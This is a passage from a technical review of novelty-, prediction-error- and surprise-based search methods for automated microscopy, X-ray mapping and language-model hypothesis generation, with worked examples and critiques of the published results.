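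Better settings don't reliably prevent this. In *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment* (2024), Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues used stored electron-microscope data to test different patch sizes, scalarizers and rules for choosing points. Many combinations trapped the search, and the team found none that worked well everywhere.

Measurements sometimes cluster for good reason, however. A deep-kernel program doesn't use positions, but its search can still stay in one area. Pratiush and colleagues (2026) suggest that the behavior of interest may occur only there, or that the search may be stuck among patches its model treats as alike. They add that nobody can cleanly separate these two explanations during an experiment. In one of Kalinin's simulated sessions, a search for strong responses correctly stayed in the region where responses were strongest.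 A search guided by uncertainty also visited an isolated feature on the other side of the image, which the first search's goal gave no reason to measure.

### Looking for new scalarizer values

Pratiush and colleagues combined BEACON, the novelty search by Tang and colleagues, with deep kernel learning, so that the program could work directly from image patches. After each measurement, the program retrains its model and draws a random value ŷ(x) for each unmeasured patch x, from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and variance. As in the original BEACON, the score is the mean distance to the k nearest earlier results:

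α(x) = [|ŷ(x) − y₁| + … + |ŷ(x) − yₖ|] / k,

where y₁ to yₖ are those nearest results. All the y values are scalarizer values, such as loop areas.

The researchers compared this program with expected improvement and maximum-uncertainty sampling, using two measures of coverage. For coverage of outcomes, they divided the range of scalarizer values into equal intervals and measured the share of intervals that a search had visited. This measure requires a complete map of the sample, so it works only on stored data. For coverage of structures, they grouped similar image patches into clusters and measured the share of clusters visited.

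| Test | Coverage of outcomes | Coverage of structures | Where the searches measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored hysteresis loops from lead titanate, 300 steps | BEACON rose faster and stayed ahead, but the others ended at similar values | BEACON highest | Expected improvement collapsed onto a small region, maximum uncertainty did so less severely, and BEACON spread out |
| Stored energy-loss spectra from nanoparticles | Similar for all three | BEACON clearly highest | Expected improvement stayed in two small regions, maximum uncertainty mostly in the center, and BEACON covered the image almost evenly |
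| Live X-ray measurements of mixed nanoparticles, 100 steps | Not measurable | BEACON substantially highest | The two standard methods clustered, and BEACON spread out |

BEACON's clearer gain was therefore in the variety of structures it visited, although its formula rewards variety in outcomes. In the energy-loss data, the scalarizer mostly has one level on the particles and another in the gaps between them, and it declines gradually at the outer edge of the cluster. Any search that visits both particles and gaps soon covers much of the scalarizer's range.

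Visiting more structures could still be useful, because places with the same scalarizer value may have different spectra. But the coverage measure counts image patches, so it does not show that the spectra were more varied.

On the lead titanate data, the program also learned to predict loop area about as accurately as maximum-uncertainty sampling did, with fewer fluctuations. The error of the expected-improvement search fluctuated throughout, which Pratiush and colleagues attribute to a model that was accurate in one region and inaccurate across the rest of the film.

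The live run used a sample containing cadmium sulfide rods of two lengths, cadmium selenide platelets and several kinds of quantum dot. The scalarizer was the strength of the X-ray signal from selenium. Each measurement took about 3 seconds and retraining the model about 2.4, so 100 steps took around nine minutes. Calculating the novelty scores added only 0.05 seconds per step, compared with 0.02 for the standard methods.

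The run shows that the method is practical on a working microscope, but someone had to choose selenium beforehand as the element to follow. Neither a cadmium sulfide rod nor a bare patch of the support contains selenium, so a search for new selenium values would treat them as the same outcome. The program could therefore find an unusual sulfide rod only by accident.

### A missing comparison with random sampling

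None of the three tests included random sampling, which would also have spread the measurements across the image and can be a strong competitor on coverage. Suppose the lead titanate map has 6,400 places, about the size that Pratiush and colleagues mention, and a program measures 300 of them at random. If loop areas in a given interval occur at 64 places, the program has a 95 percent chance of measuring at least one of them. If they occur at only 10 places, the chance is 38 percent. Random sampling would therefore find most of the common outcomes, so a novelty search should be judged on whether it finds the rare ones.

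Tang and colleagues did beat random sampling with the original BEACON on other kinds of data, but their program draws one random function for the whole input space, so similar inputs get similar values. Pratiush and colleagues write their formula as a separate draw for each place. Among 6,400 separate draws with equal uncertainty, the highest will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above its mean, and which place gets it is random. If the software follows the formula, some of the even spread across the image may come from chance rather than from a search for new outcomes.

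### The elite set

Tang and colleagues compare each candidate with the whole archive, whereas the microscope version by Pratiush and colleagues compares it with an "elite set", the top fraction of results by a user-defined criterion. They describe these results as the physics already known to be interesting, and the program looks for responses far from them.

This can make a familiar result look new. Suppose a program has measured ten places and found 1 at eight of them and 9 and 10 at the other two. The elite set, the top fifth, contains only 9 and 10, and k is 2.

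| Predicted result | Score against the elite set | Score against the full archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the full archive, the program would aim for 5, in the middle of the gap. With the elite set, it would aim for another 1, which would score 8.5 however many times it had already been found, as long as the elite set stayed the same. A new record of 12 would score much less, because the formula mostly rewards low values while the elite set contains only high ones.

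The effect can limit itself, because the top fraction includes more results as the experiment goes on. If the next ten results were also 1, the top fifth would contain 9, 10, 1 and 1, and another 1 would score 0. But the program would have used ten measurements to repeat a result it already had eight times.

In the live run, the formula would favor places with little selenium as long as the elite set held the selenium-rich ones. Yet Pratiush and colleagues write that the selenium signal directed the search toward selenium-rich particles, which would happen with expected improvement but not with a search for values far from the highest.

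BEACON covered the outcomes at least as well as its rivals, so the published results don't look like those of a program stuck on low values. The random draws may have helped, or the software may differ from the formula. The paper is inconsistent about where the program measures distance. Its formula and explanation use distances between scalarizer values, while its algorithm listing uses distances in the compressed space that the neural network makes from the image patches.

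The two versions would be different searches. Distances between compressed patches reward unfamiliar structures, so the large gain in structural coverage would be expected. If the distances are between scalarizer values, the same gain is a more surprising side effect. The paper's text alone does not show which version produced the results. Comparing each candidate with every earlier scalarizer value, as Tang and colleagues do, would remove both the ambiguity and the elite-set problem.

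### Five ways to score a whole curve

A program can also score novelty from the whole hysteresis loop, so nobody has to choose a feature such as its area. Bulanadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026; first online October 2025) did this in *Beyond Optimization* with a method called INS2ANE. It combines a novelty score with SANE's sampling strategy, which moves the search between several regions.

After each measurement, the program compares all the loops collected so far and gives each one a novelty score. A deep-kernel model learns to predict this score from the image patches, and the program looks for patches where the predicted score is high. The novelty score replaces loop area in an otherwise ordinary search. It is still a scalarizer, but each loop's score depends on the other loops.

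There are many ways to calculate such a score. Bulanadi and colleagues tried five on a stored set of 10,000 loops from lead titanate.

| Score | What makes a loop novel | What it rated as most novel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | It lies far from the average loop | Out-of-plane domains, then in-plane domains | Reject |
| One-class support vector machine | It lies toward or beyond a boundary drawn around most of the loops | Much the same as distance to centroid | Reject |
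| Local outlier factor | It has fewer close neighbors than its neighbors have | Domain walls only | Set aside |
| Nearest neighbors | It lies far from the loops most like it | One out-of-plane domain, with the walls also fairly high | Keep |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts through the data separate it from the rest | Similar to nearest neighbors, but with more weight on the walls | Keep |

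The researchers rejected the first two scores because of noise. The in-plane domains give a weak signal, so noise makes up more of each loop there, and both scores rated the domains as moderately novel. The local outlier factor would suit a study of walls, but the team wanted to explore the domains as well. They note that the rejected scores might suit other materials.

Although nobody had to specify that loop area mattered, choosing a score still required knowing that the in-plane loops were noisy and that the domains deserved attention. The team could also see how each score rated the entire film before choosing one. A researcher with a new sample would not have those ratings and would have to choose a score based on experience with similar materials or on the first few loops.

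### What the novelty scores achieved

Bulanadi and colleagues then simulated experiments on the same data, with 10 starting points and 200 further measurements. One search aimed for large loop areas, while others aimed for novelty, with or without SANE's strategy. The team judged the searches by their error in predicting loop area across the film and by the variability of the loops they collected. Variability is the standard deviation among the loops at each moment of the voltage sweep, averaged over the sweep. The prediction error began at 0.24 and the variability at 0.14.

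| What the search aimed for | Prediction error during the run | Variability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Large loop area | Fell to 0.18 after 80 measurements, then rose to 0.30 | About 0.14 |
| Novelty by isolation forest | Fell to 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Novelty by nearest neighbors | Fell to 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Isolation forest with SANE | Rose to 0.29 after 40 measurements, then fell to 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbors with SANE | Rose to 0.39 after 30 measurements, then fell to 0.16 | 0.15 |

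The search for large areas ended with the worst predictions of loop area. It found many of the largest loops, near the walls of the out-of-plane domains, but rarely measured elsewhere. Its model predicted large loops near the walls of every out-of-plane domain, although the domain at the bottom of the image responded more strongly than the one in the center. The novelty searches kept moving between different kinds of domain, which gave their models a wider range of examples.

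Novelty scores could produce this result without being especially good at choosing measurements. In Kalinin's simulations, random sampling also gave better predictions than a greedy search for strong responses. Bulanadi and colleagues give no prediction error for random sampling, so part of their improvement may come from avoiding repeated measurements of the same region.

The random baseline for variability averaged 0.140 across 2,000 simulated samples of 200 places, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The isolation-forest searches were far above this baseline, at 0.17. The nearest-neighbor searches were only modestly above it, at 0.15, and the search for large areas did no better than chance.

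But a search can find highly variable signals without covering their range well. Suppose that, at one moment in the sweep, the possible signals run from 0 to 10. Finding each whole number once gives a standard deviation of 3.2, while finding only 0 and 10, equally often, gives 5 despite missing everything between them. The isolation forest favors loops with extreme values, so some of its advantage may come from this property of the measure, though the better predictions suggest that it did more than collect extremes.

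Adding SANE's strategy made predictions much worse early on, because the program first measured densely around a few unusual places. Between 80 and 140 measurements, it gave the isolation-forest search the lowest prediction error of any method. By the end, variability was the same with and without the strategy, and prediction error was about the same.

### On the microscope

The team also ran INS2ANE on a live microscope. Each run began with 10 random points and stopped at 100 loops. The tip applied up to 20 volts, which can permanently change the material, so testing two methods on the same spot would have been unfair. The researchers instead tested each method on four different areas of the film. One of the four comparisons used the isolation forest, and the other three used nearest neighbors.

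In the isolation-forest comparison, the search for large loops went to the domain walls, as expected, and took almost no data from a large in-plane domain in one corner. The variability of its loops gradually declined, whereas in the searches that used novelty scores, variability jumped at the start and then slowly fell. In the version that used SANE's strategy, it jumped again after about 30 steps, when the search seems to have found another unusual region.

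Four areas is a small sample, particularly when the areas differ. The early jump in variability is more convincing because it matches the larger simulated test, but the second jump could depend on the contents of one area.

Bulanadi and colleagues suggest starting with a novelty search to build an accurate model, then switching to a search for a chosen property. They found that novelty scoring and strategic sampling help at different stages, and that nobody can tell in advance when to switch between them. They propose leaving that decision to an expert watching the run, who would then have less to specify at the start but more to judge later.

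### Three shapes in a solar-cell film

A novelty search can also find patterns for experts to interpret. Gong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Structure-Property Relationship Discovery with Multimodal Machine Learning and Self-Driving Microscopy*, applied one to a film of halide perovskite, a solar cell material. The team wanted to know how the film's small crystal grains and the boundaries between them affect the flow of current. At each chosen place, the tip swept the voltage up and down while the microscope recorded the current.

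The program looks for two kinds of novelty. A deep-kernel model predicts how unusual the current curve will be at each unmeasured place, and the program combines this prediction with a score for how much the place's image differs from the images of places already measured. It started with 10 measurements and chose 200 more.

The variety of both images and curves rose sharply for about 20 steps and then gradually declined, with occasional jumps. The researchers expected some decline, because a finite sample eventually runs out of new things to find. Jumps in image variety and curve variety often came at different steps, which the researchers took as a sign that the two scores complement each other.

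After the run, the team trained two neural networks to arrange the images and curves on a shared map, so that places with similar structure and current lay close together. They identified three kinds of curve on the map and named them after playing-card suits.

| Name | Voltages at which the upward and downward curves separate | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Club | About 0.5 to 1.0 volts | Mostly inside grains |
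| Heart | About 0 to 0.5 volts, and again from 0.7 to 1.3 | Grain boundaries and points where three grains meet |
| Diamond | About 1.3 to 1.5 volts | Boundaries with a sharp edge on one side and a smoother, deeper slope on the other |

At the lopsided boundaries that gave diamond curves, current began to flow only at about 1.3 volts, compared with 0.2 volts at the other two kinds, and it remained much weaker. The researchers suggest that a local energy barrier blocks the charge there, but they leave the exact mechanism to future work.

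The three kinds differ mainly in the voltage at which the upward and downward curves separate. The total area between the curves, an obvious scalarizer for this film, would not have shown this difference. Comparing whole curves helped to preserve it here, even though the team had not specified it beforehand.

People still had to recognize the three kinds and decide what they meant. One part of the shared map had no clear link between structure and current, and the team drew no conclusions from it. They suspect causes that the images can't show, such as defects below the surface or variations in composition. They did not run another method for comparison, so 210 random measurements might have revealed the same three kinds.

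### Keeping novelty and response separate

PATHFINDER, which Barakati and colleagues published in April 2026, searches for unusual structures and strong responses at the same time. Unlike the methods that compare scalarizer values or curves, it looks for novelty in the input space. It can do this because it has an image of every candidate patch before it takes any spectra.

A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each patch into a code of a few numbers, from which it can approximately reconstruct the patch. A patch is novel if its code is far from the codes of other patches. The response is an ordinary scalarizer, such as the intensity in one band of a spectrum, and a deep-kernel model predicts it where the microscope hasn't measured.

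The program keeps the two scores separate and builds a Pareto front, choosing each measurement by its expected hypervolume improvement. With two scores, the hypervolume is an area. Suppose the program has measured one place with a novelty of 2 and a response of 8, and another with a novelty of 6 and a response of 4. Each result and a reference point, here (0, 0), are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the two rectangles together cover an area of 32. A candidate's hypervolume improvement is the area it would add. Since the response is uncertain, the program averages the improvement over its model's predicted distribution of responses.

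The reference point can change the choice, as these three candidates show when their scores are known exactly:

| Candidate | Novelty | Response | Gain with reference point (0, 0) | Gain with reference point (−5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

C adds nothing, because the second measured place is better on both scores. With the reference point at (0, 0), the program would choose A, a compromise between the two earlier results. With the lower reference point, it would choose B, which is very unusual but hardly responds. The researcher sets no weights, but where the reference point sits affects how strongly the program favors extremes.

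### How PATHFINDER performed

Barakati and colleagues first tested the program on stored energy-loss data from indium oxide nanoparticles, with 7,755 candidate patches and 10 random starting points. The response was the intensity between 0.4 and 0.5 electronvolts. The program found a wide range of compromises between novelty and response. It kept sampling across the image and returned repeatedly to the region around an interface.

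They then ran it live on a lead titanate film, with 10 random measurements followed by 50 that the program chose. The response was the strength of the film's nonlinearity, or how far its movement departs from being proportional to the applied voltage. The program concentrated on junctions and boundaries between domains but kept sampling different kinds of structure. The map of unusual structures overlapped only partly with the map of predicted response, which supports keeping the two scores separate.

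The experiments mainly compared two definitions of novelty. In the static version, the program compares each patch with all the patches in the image, so a rare structure stays novel even after the microscope has measured several examples. In the adaptive version, it compares each patch only with those already measured. The adaptive version explored more of the space of codes in the same number of steps and kept making large jumps between different structures.

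Barakati and colleagues plot this difference but do not quantify it. The outcome is plausible, since the adaptive version rewards moving away from earlier measurements and the test measures how widely the search explored. The researchers did not run a search for response alone under the same conditions, so the experiments don't establish how much the second objective reduced the tendency to collapse.

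The adaptive formula that they give as an example also has a weakness. It defines the novelty of a patch as

R₁ = the largest distance between its code and the code of any measured patch.

Suppose codes are single numbers and the microscope has measured patches at 0 and 10. A patch at 0.1 almost repeats the first, but its largest distance from a measured patch is 9.9. A patch at 5 is unlike either, and its largest distance is 5. The formula therefore scores the near-copy higher. A new measurement also can't lower the scores of the patches around it, although it may raise the scores of patches farther away. The distance to the nearest measured patch would correctly rank the near-copy below the patch at 5, with scores of 0.1 and 5. Barakati and colleagues allow a measure based on nearby patches as an alternative, which would be the safer choice.

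Even with a better formula, PATHFINDER could miss a strange spectrum from an ordinary-looking patch. The patch would have a low novelty score, and the program would receive only one number from the spectrum. If the strange feature lay outside the chosen energy band, that number would be ordinary too.

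## Rewarding prediction error, information and surprise

A program that predicts whole spectra can detect an ordinary-looking patch with a strange spectrum, which PATHFINDER would miss. Its prediction for that patch will be badly wrong, and the error is a reason to measure similar patches. Such methods reward a measurement for how much the program learns from it, regardless of the result's value or rarity. Someone still has to choose the measure of learning that replaces the scalarizer.

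### Expected information gain

One such measure is seventy years old. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's work to calculate how much an experiment should teach. He was interested in experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The scientist lists the possible hypotheses θ and gives each a probability. The uncertainty of the list is its entropy,

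H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ),

which is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the average amount by which its result y should reduce this entropy:

EIG(e) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | e) H(θ | y, e),

where the sum covers every possible result.

Suppose a scientist thinks a dim region of a film is equally likely to be still ferroelectric or no longer ferroelectric. Three measurements are possible, and each gives an open or a closed hysteresis loop.

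| Measurement | Chance of an open loop if ferroelectric | Chance of an open loop if not | Entropy of the result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Quick | 90% | 50% | 0.88 bits | 0.15 bits |
| With a broken tip | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |

The careful measurement leaves the scientist 90 percent sure of one hypothesis or the other. That state has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53. The broken tip gives a result that is just as hard to predict but teaches nothing, as an equivalent formula makes clear:

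EIG(e) = H(y | e) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, e).

The first term is the entropy of the result. The second is the entropy that would remain if the scientist knew which hypothesis was true, and it comes only from noise.

Sampling where the model is most uncertain is a special case of maximizing information gain. With a Gaussian process, one measurement gives ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits about the function, where s is the model's uncertainty at that place and n is the noise. The most uncertain place is also the most informative if the noise is the same everywhere, but not always if the noise varies. For example, a measurement gives 0.16 bits where s = 2 and n = 4, but 1.16 bits where s = 1 and n = 0.5.

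These calculations require a model of the system that gives the probability of every result under every hypothesis. The percentages in the table are a small model of this kind. A physicist exploring an unfamiliar film may have no such model for the shape of a hysteresis loop, and may not have thought of the right hypothesis. If the film has a third kind of order, the formula assigns no value to a measurement's ability to reveal it.

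The choice of hypotheses also determines what counts as information. A measurement that establishes the film's thickness is valuable only if the hypotheses include thickness. With expected information gain, the expert therefore doesn't have to choose a feature of the spectrum, but must write down how the material might behave. Statisticians also don't universally agree on what qualifies as a measure of information (Ginebra, 2007, *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*).

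### Measuring where a model predicts badly

A neural network can learn to predict spectra from examples, without a physical model. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration to Optimize Structure-Property Learning in Microscopy*, Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues (2025) used the prediction errors of such a network to guide a microscope. They argue that the best scalarizer is difficult or even impossible to find when the goal is to predict whole spectra from images.

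Their method gives a curiosity reward, which is a reward for measuring where a model is likely to be wrong. On a lead titanate film it worked as follows:

1. The microscope imaged the film, and an autoencoder compressed each patch of 11 by 11 pixels into a short code.
2. The tip recorded hysteresis loops, each with 64 points, at 30 starting places.
3. One network learned to predict the loop from the image patch.
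4. A second network learned to predict the first one's error from the patch's code.
5. The program scored every patch, partly by its predicted error, and added the loop from the highest-scoring patch to the data.
6. Both networks trained again, and the program returned to step 5 until it had chosen 170 places.

The second network is necessary because nobody can know the first one's error at a place before measuring there. The errors it must predict shrink as the first network learns, so the team divided each error by the average error. The second network then had to learn only which patches were harder than others.

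The method is sensitive to its starting points. If they leave out some kind of structure, the second network has no evidence that the first predicts it badly. The team suggests grouping the patches by their codes and starting with one from each group. The score for choosing a patch also includes a reward for unfamiliar structure:

A = (1 − e^(−λn)) C + e^(−λn) E,

where C is the predicted error, E is the reward for distance from patches already measured, n is the number of measurements so far, and λ sets how fast the emphasis shifts. With λ = 0.02, for example, E would have 55 percent of the weight after 30 measurements and 2 percent after 200. The distance reward is

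E = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …),

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances to the measured patches. The nearest patch has the most influence, which avoids the weakness in PATHFINDER's adaptive formula. With measured codes at 0 and 10, a near-copy at 0.1 scores about 0.1 and a patch at 5 scores 2.5.

Vatsavai and colleagues ran 100 trials on stored data and compared the method with random sampling. The first network's final overall error was lower when the program chose the places. Most of these places lay on domain walls, with a few clusters inside the domains. The lower error is stronger evidence than a map of well-spread points because the search was supposed to reduce error, and several of the novelty studies had no random baseline. But the score combines predicted error with distance, and the team did not test distance alone, so some of the gain may come from visiting varied structures.

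A variation added a measure of the first network's uncertainty, found by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much its predictions changed. This lowered the error on the ten worst-predicted places but not the overall error. Rare structures have little effect on an average, so which version is better depends on how much the scientist cares about them.

Another experiment in the paper used a different pair of networks and a parameter, β, that set whether the program favored high or low predicted errors. The program started with 245 places and chose 200 more. With β = 1, it chose places around domain walls, where its errors were indeed high. With β = 0, it chose places where its errors were lower than at random places. The second network's predictions therefore distinguished hard places from easy ones. With β = 0.5, the formula favors both very high and very low predicted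 errors over moderate ones.

The method still reduces each spectrum to a number, the mean squared difference between the predicted and measured loops. This weights every point equally and penalizes large misses heavily. At a single point, missing a peak of height 100 by 10 percent adds four times as much to the error as missing a peak of height 5 completely. A scientist interested in the small peak would need to rescale the spectra or change the error measure.

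### The noise trap

Prediction error has a weakness that expected information gain avoids. If a region of the film gives only noise, the first network will always predict it badly, the second will learn to expect large errors there, and the microscope will keep going back. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, as Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. A program that seeks prediction errors can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because watching never makes the next frame predictable.

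One answer is to reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls. Suppose three rounds of measurements in a noisy region give errors of 5, 5 and 5, and three rounds near a domain wall give 4, 3 and 2. A program rewarded for high error would choose the noisy region, while one rewarded for progress would choose the wall.

Learning progress is harder to measure than error, however, because seeing a trend takes several measurements in each region. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a system in which a language model revises written hypotheses about how its environment responds. Rewarding prediction error worked best in that system, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The same difficulty would arise with a microscope limited to 200 loops.

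Vatsavai and colleagues acknowledge the trap and suggest three remedies: a person could step in, the program could make some choices at random, or, when the error stops falling, it could avoid patches like those already measured. The last is a simple form of learning progress. They did not test any of the three remedies, but in their stored data the search went mainly to the domain walls, so it does not seem to have fallen into the trap.

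An error that won't fall can also be useful, because it may mean that the loop depends on something the image doesn't show, such as a defect below the surface. The team suggests using persistent errors to decide where to apply more advanced spectroscopy. They also propose replacing the first network with a physical theory, so that the microscope would look for places where the theory fails. Researchers would then have to work out whether the theory or the instrument was at fault.

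### Predicting loops from images, or images from loops

Vatsavai and colleagues tried the method on the live microscope with another lead titanate film, which had a more complicated pattern of domains. In one run the first network predicted loops from images, and in the other it predicted images from loops. Predicting loops sent the tip mostly to the darker parts of the image, while predicting images spread the measurements over many kinds of domain.

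Several structures can give the same loop. For example, two patches may be identical except that one is rotated by 90 degrees. A network that predicts loops from images can learn both easily, because the correct output is the same. But a network that predicts images from loops receives the same input for both patches, so it can't determine which way the domain wall runs. Its error stays high even with perfect data, so this ambiguity can trap a search that rewards prediction error, just as noise can.

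The two runs may also have differed for a more practical reason. Before measuring a patch, the program has its image but not its loop, so it can calculate how unfamiliar the patch is to a network that takes images as input, but not to one that takes loops. The team says that only random choices can add exploration when the network takes loops.

They conclude that one run can't serve both purposes, and that the user must choose the first direction to learn how a structure behaves or the second to infer structure from behavior.

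### Measuring where results change quickly

At large X-ray facilities, scientists often want to map how a material changes with temperature or composition. They want to see every phase at least once and to locate the boundaries between phases precisely. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, consulted staff and users at such a facility, Brookhaven's National Synchrotron Light Source II, and turned this preference into a formula. The value of measurement i is

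U(i) = Σ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) exp(−h(xᵢ, xⱼ)² / 2hᵢ²).

The sum covers all other measurements j. The function g is the distance between two results, h is the distance between two inputs, and hᵢ is the distance from input i to its nearest measured neighbor. A measurement has a high value if its result differs greatly from the results at nearby inputs.

Suppose a program measures 0, 0, 10 and 10 at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, then measures 10 at position 1.5.

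| Position | Result | Value before measuring at 1.5 | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 10 | – | 6.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At first the value is highest at 1 and 2, on either side of the jump. The new result shows that the jump lies between 1 and 1.5, so the value at 2 drops sharply, because hᵢ shrinks as measurements accumulate and only increasingly close neighbors count.

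The formula gives values only for places already measured. To choose where to measure next, the program fits a Gaussian process to these values and applies expected improvement or the upper confidence bound. Like the novelty scores in INS2ANE, the value function is a scalarizer that depends on the whole dataset. The search also needs exploration, because a purely greedy version failed to find the transitions.

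Carbone and colleagues tested the method on a simulated strip of material with four phases and three transitions, one nearly abrupt and two more gradual. They reconstructed the phases by drawing straight lines between the measured points, assuming that the phases could be read perfectly from every X-ray pattern. Averaged over 300 runs, the reconstruction error was about a tenth of that from an evenly spaced grid with the same number of measurements. A second simulation, of a flat sample with a wavy boundary between two phases, showed a similar improvement, also over 300 runs.

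They also tried a form of Bayesian inference that groups the results into clusters and measures where the cluster is hardest to predict. The method depended strongly on the chosen number of clusters, and in the second simulation it did worse than the grid even with the best number. A more accurate model of the material would probably have helped, but the value function is meant to work without a model.

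The tenfold gain depends on sharp boundaries. When a material changes gradually, a grid does about as well. The third test used real X-ray data from barium titanate, which passes through four phases as its temperature changes. The transitions are so subtle that sampling guided by the plain distance between patterns did no better than conventional sampling. The team then trained neural networks on simulated patterns of the four phases and used them to calculate a new distance between the measured patterns. Guided by this distance, the program concentrated on the transitions. But grid sampling reconstructed the phase proportions as well or better, because they changed gradually in the bulk sample.

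The formula's main weakness is that it treats any difference between neighbors as a change, even if the difference is only noise. Suppose a spectrum has 100 channels, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Two measurements of the same material will typically be a distance of about 1.4 apart. If part of the sample is three times as noisy, the distance there will be about 4.2, and the program will give that part a higher value even though the material isn't changing. Carbone and colleagues recommend using a distance that noise doesn't affect, but choosing one requires some knowledge of what the signal looks like.

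A scientist can also use the value function to interpret data without letting it choose experiments. In a fourth example, the team colored the results of 375 nanoparticle syntheses by value. Reactor conditions that produced particles with no absorption got low values because neighboring conditions gave the same result. An anomaly-detection program could have flagged these blank spectra as outliers. The highest values marked conditions where a small change to the recipe greatly changed the spectrum.

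### Surprise as a change of belief

When the experiment is an analysis of existing data, a language model can supply both the hypotheses and the beliefs about them. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a system that starts from a dataset without a research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data and uses the results to propose more. The system's reward is Bayesian surprise, the distance between the model's belief in a hypothesis before and after the test:

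surprise = ∫ p_after(b) log [p_after(b) / p_before(b)] db,

where b is the probability that the data support the hypothesis.

This is closely related to expected information gain, which is the average surprise over an experiment's possible results. In the film example, the quick measurement gives 0.06 bits of surprise if the loop is open and 0.35 bits if it is closed. The loop has a 70 percent chance of being open, so the average is 0.15 bits, as in the table.

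To measure belief, the program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then shows it the test results and asks another 30 times. If the model answers "true" k times before and k′ times after, the two beliefs are the distributions

before: Beta(1 + k, 31 − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + k′, 61 − k − k′).

A Beta distribution describes an uncertain probability, and it narrows as the counts grow. In the original version, a hypothesis is considered surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5, as these two invented cases show.

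| Hypothesis | "True" before the evidence | "True" after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.55 | No |

Belief falls by 0.33 in both cases, but only the first fall is rewarded. In February 2026 the team replaced this sharp cutoff with a reward proportional to the change in average belief. They also replaced the yes-or-no question with one that has five possible answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans moderately toward a hypothesis answers "true" too often when it has only two options.

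The formula for the second belief includes the first set of answers because language models give too little weight to their earlier beliefs. In one check, the model's initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After 25 statements in favor and 25 against, it fell to 0.51. Combining the two sets of answers by formula gave 0.74, which preserves some of the original belief. The size of a surprise therefore depends partly on how much weight the designers give to the evidence, and that weight later became an adjustable setting.

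The program arranges hypotheses in a tree and expands the branches that have produced surprises, while still trying less-visited ones. On 21 datasets from biology, economics and other fields, with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than simpler search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. With a newer reasoning model, it did no better than a greedy search of the tree. These counts show that the search increases its own reward, but only people can judge whether the surprises are meaningful to them.

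### Whether people were surprised too

Agarwal and colleagues compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards based on the language model's direct judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from these searches.

| Reward | Surprising to people | Average rating for interest | Average rating for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
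| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's own rating of surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's own rating of interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's own rating of usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief works better than asking a model whether it is surprised. But people did not find the hypotheses that surprised them most any more interesting or useful than the rest. The paper attributes this to the vagueness of "interesting" and "useful". That may be right, but scientists still want discoveries to be interesting and useful, even if those qualities are vague.

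The paper calls the raters domain experts, which overstates their expertise. The team recruited them through Prolific, an online survey service, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad scientific or technical field. Raters typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Familiarity with the subject made little difference. Agreement was 64 percent among the least familiar raters and 62 percent among the most familiar. The survey recorded only what raters believed about each hypothesis, and did not ask them again after showing the evidence.

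A search for surprises will also collect mistakes, much as a search for prediction errors collects noise. Two reviewers checked 175 of the system's tests on one dataset and judged about 98 percent of them valid. If 2 percent of tests were faulty and always gave surprising results, and 10 percent of sound tests also gave surprising results, then 1,000 tests would produce 20 surprises from faulty tests and 98 from sound ones. About one surprise in six would be a mistake. Testing hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset will also produce some apparent findings by chance.

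### Surprises that earlier findings had implied

Amayuelas and colleagues place AutoDiscovery in a small group of systems that choose their next step by what they expect to learn, but note that it keeps its results in the tree of hypotheses and doesn't update the model. The first version of AutoDiscovery measured each new belief as though nothing had been discovered yet, so a restatement of an old finding could count as another surprise.

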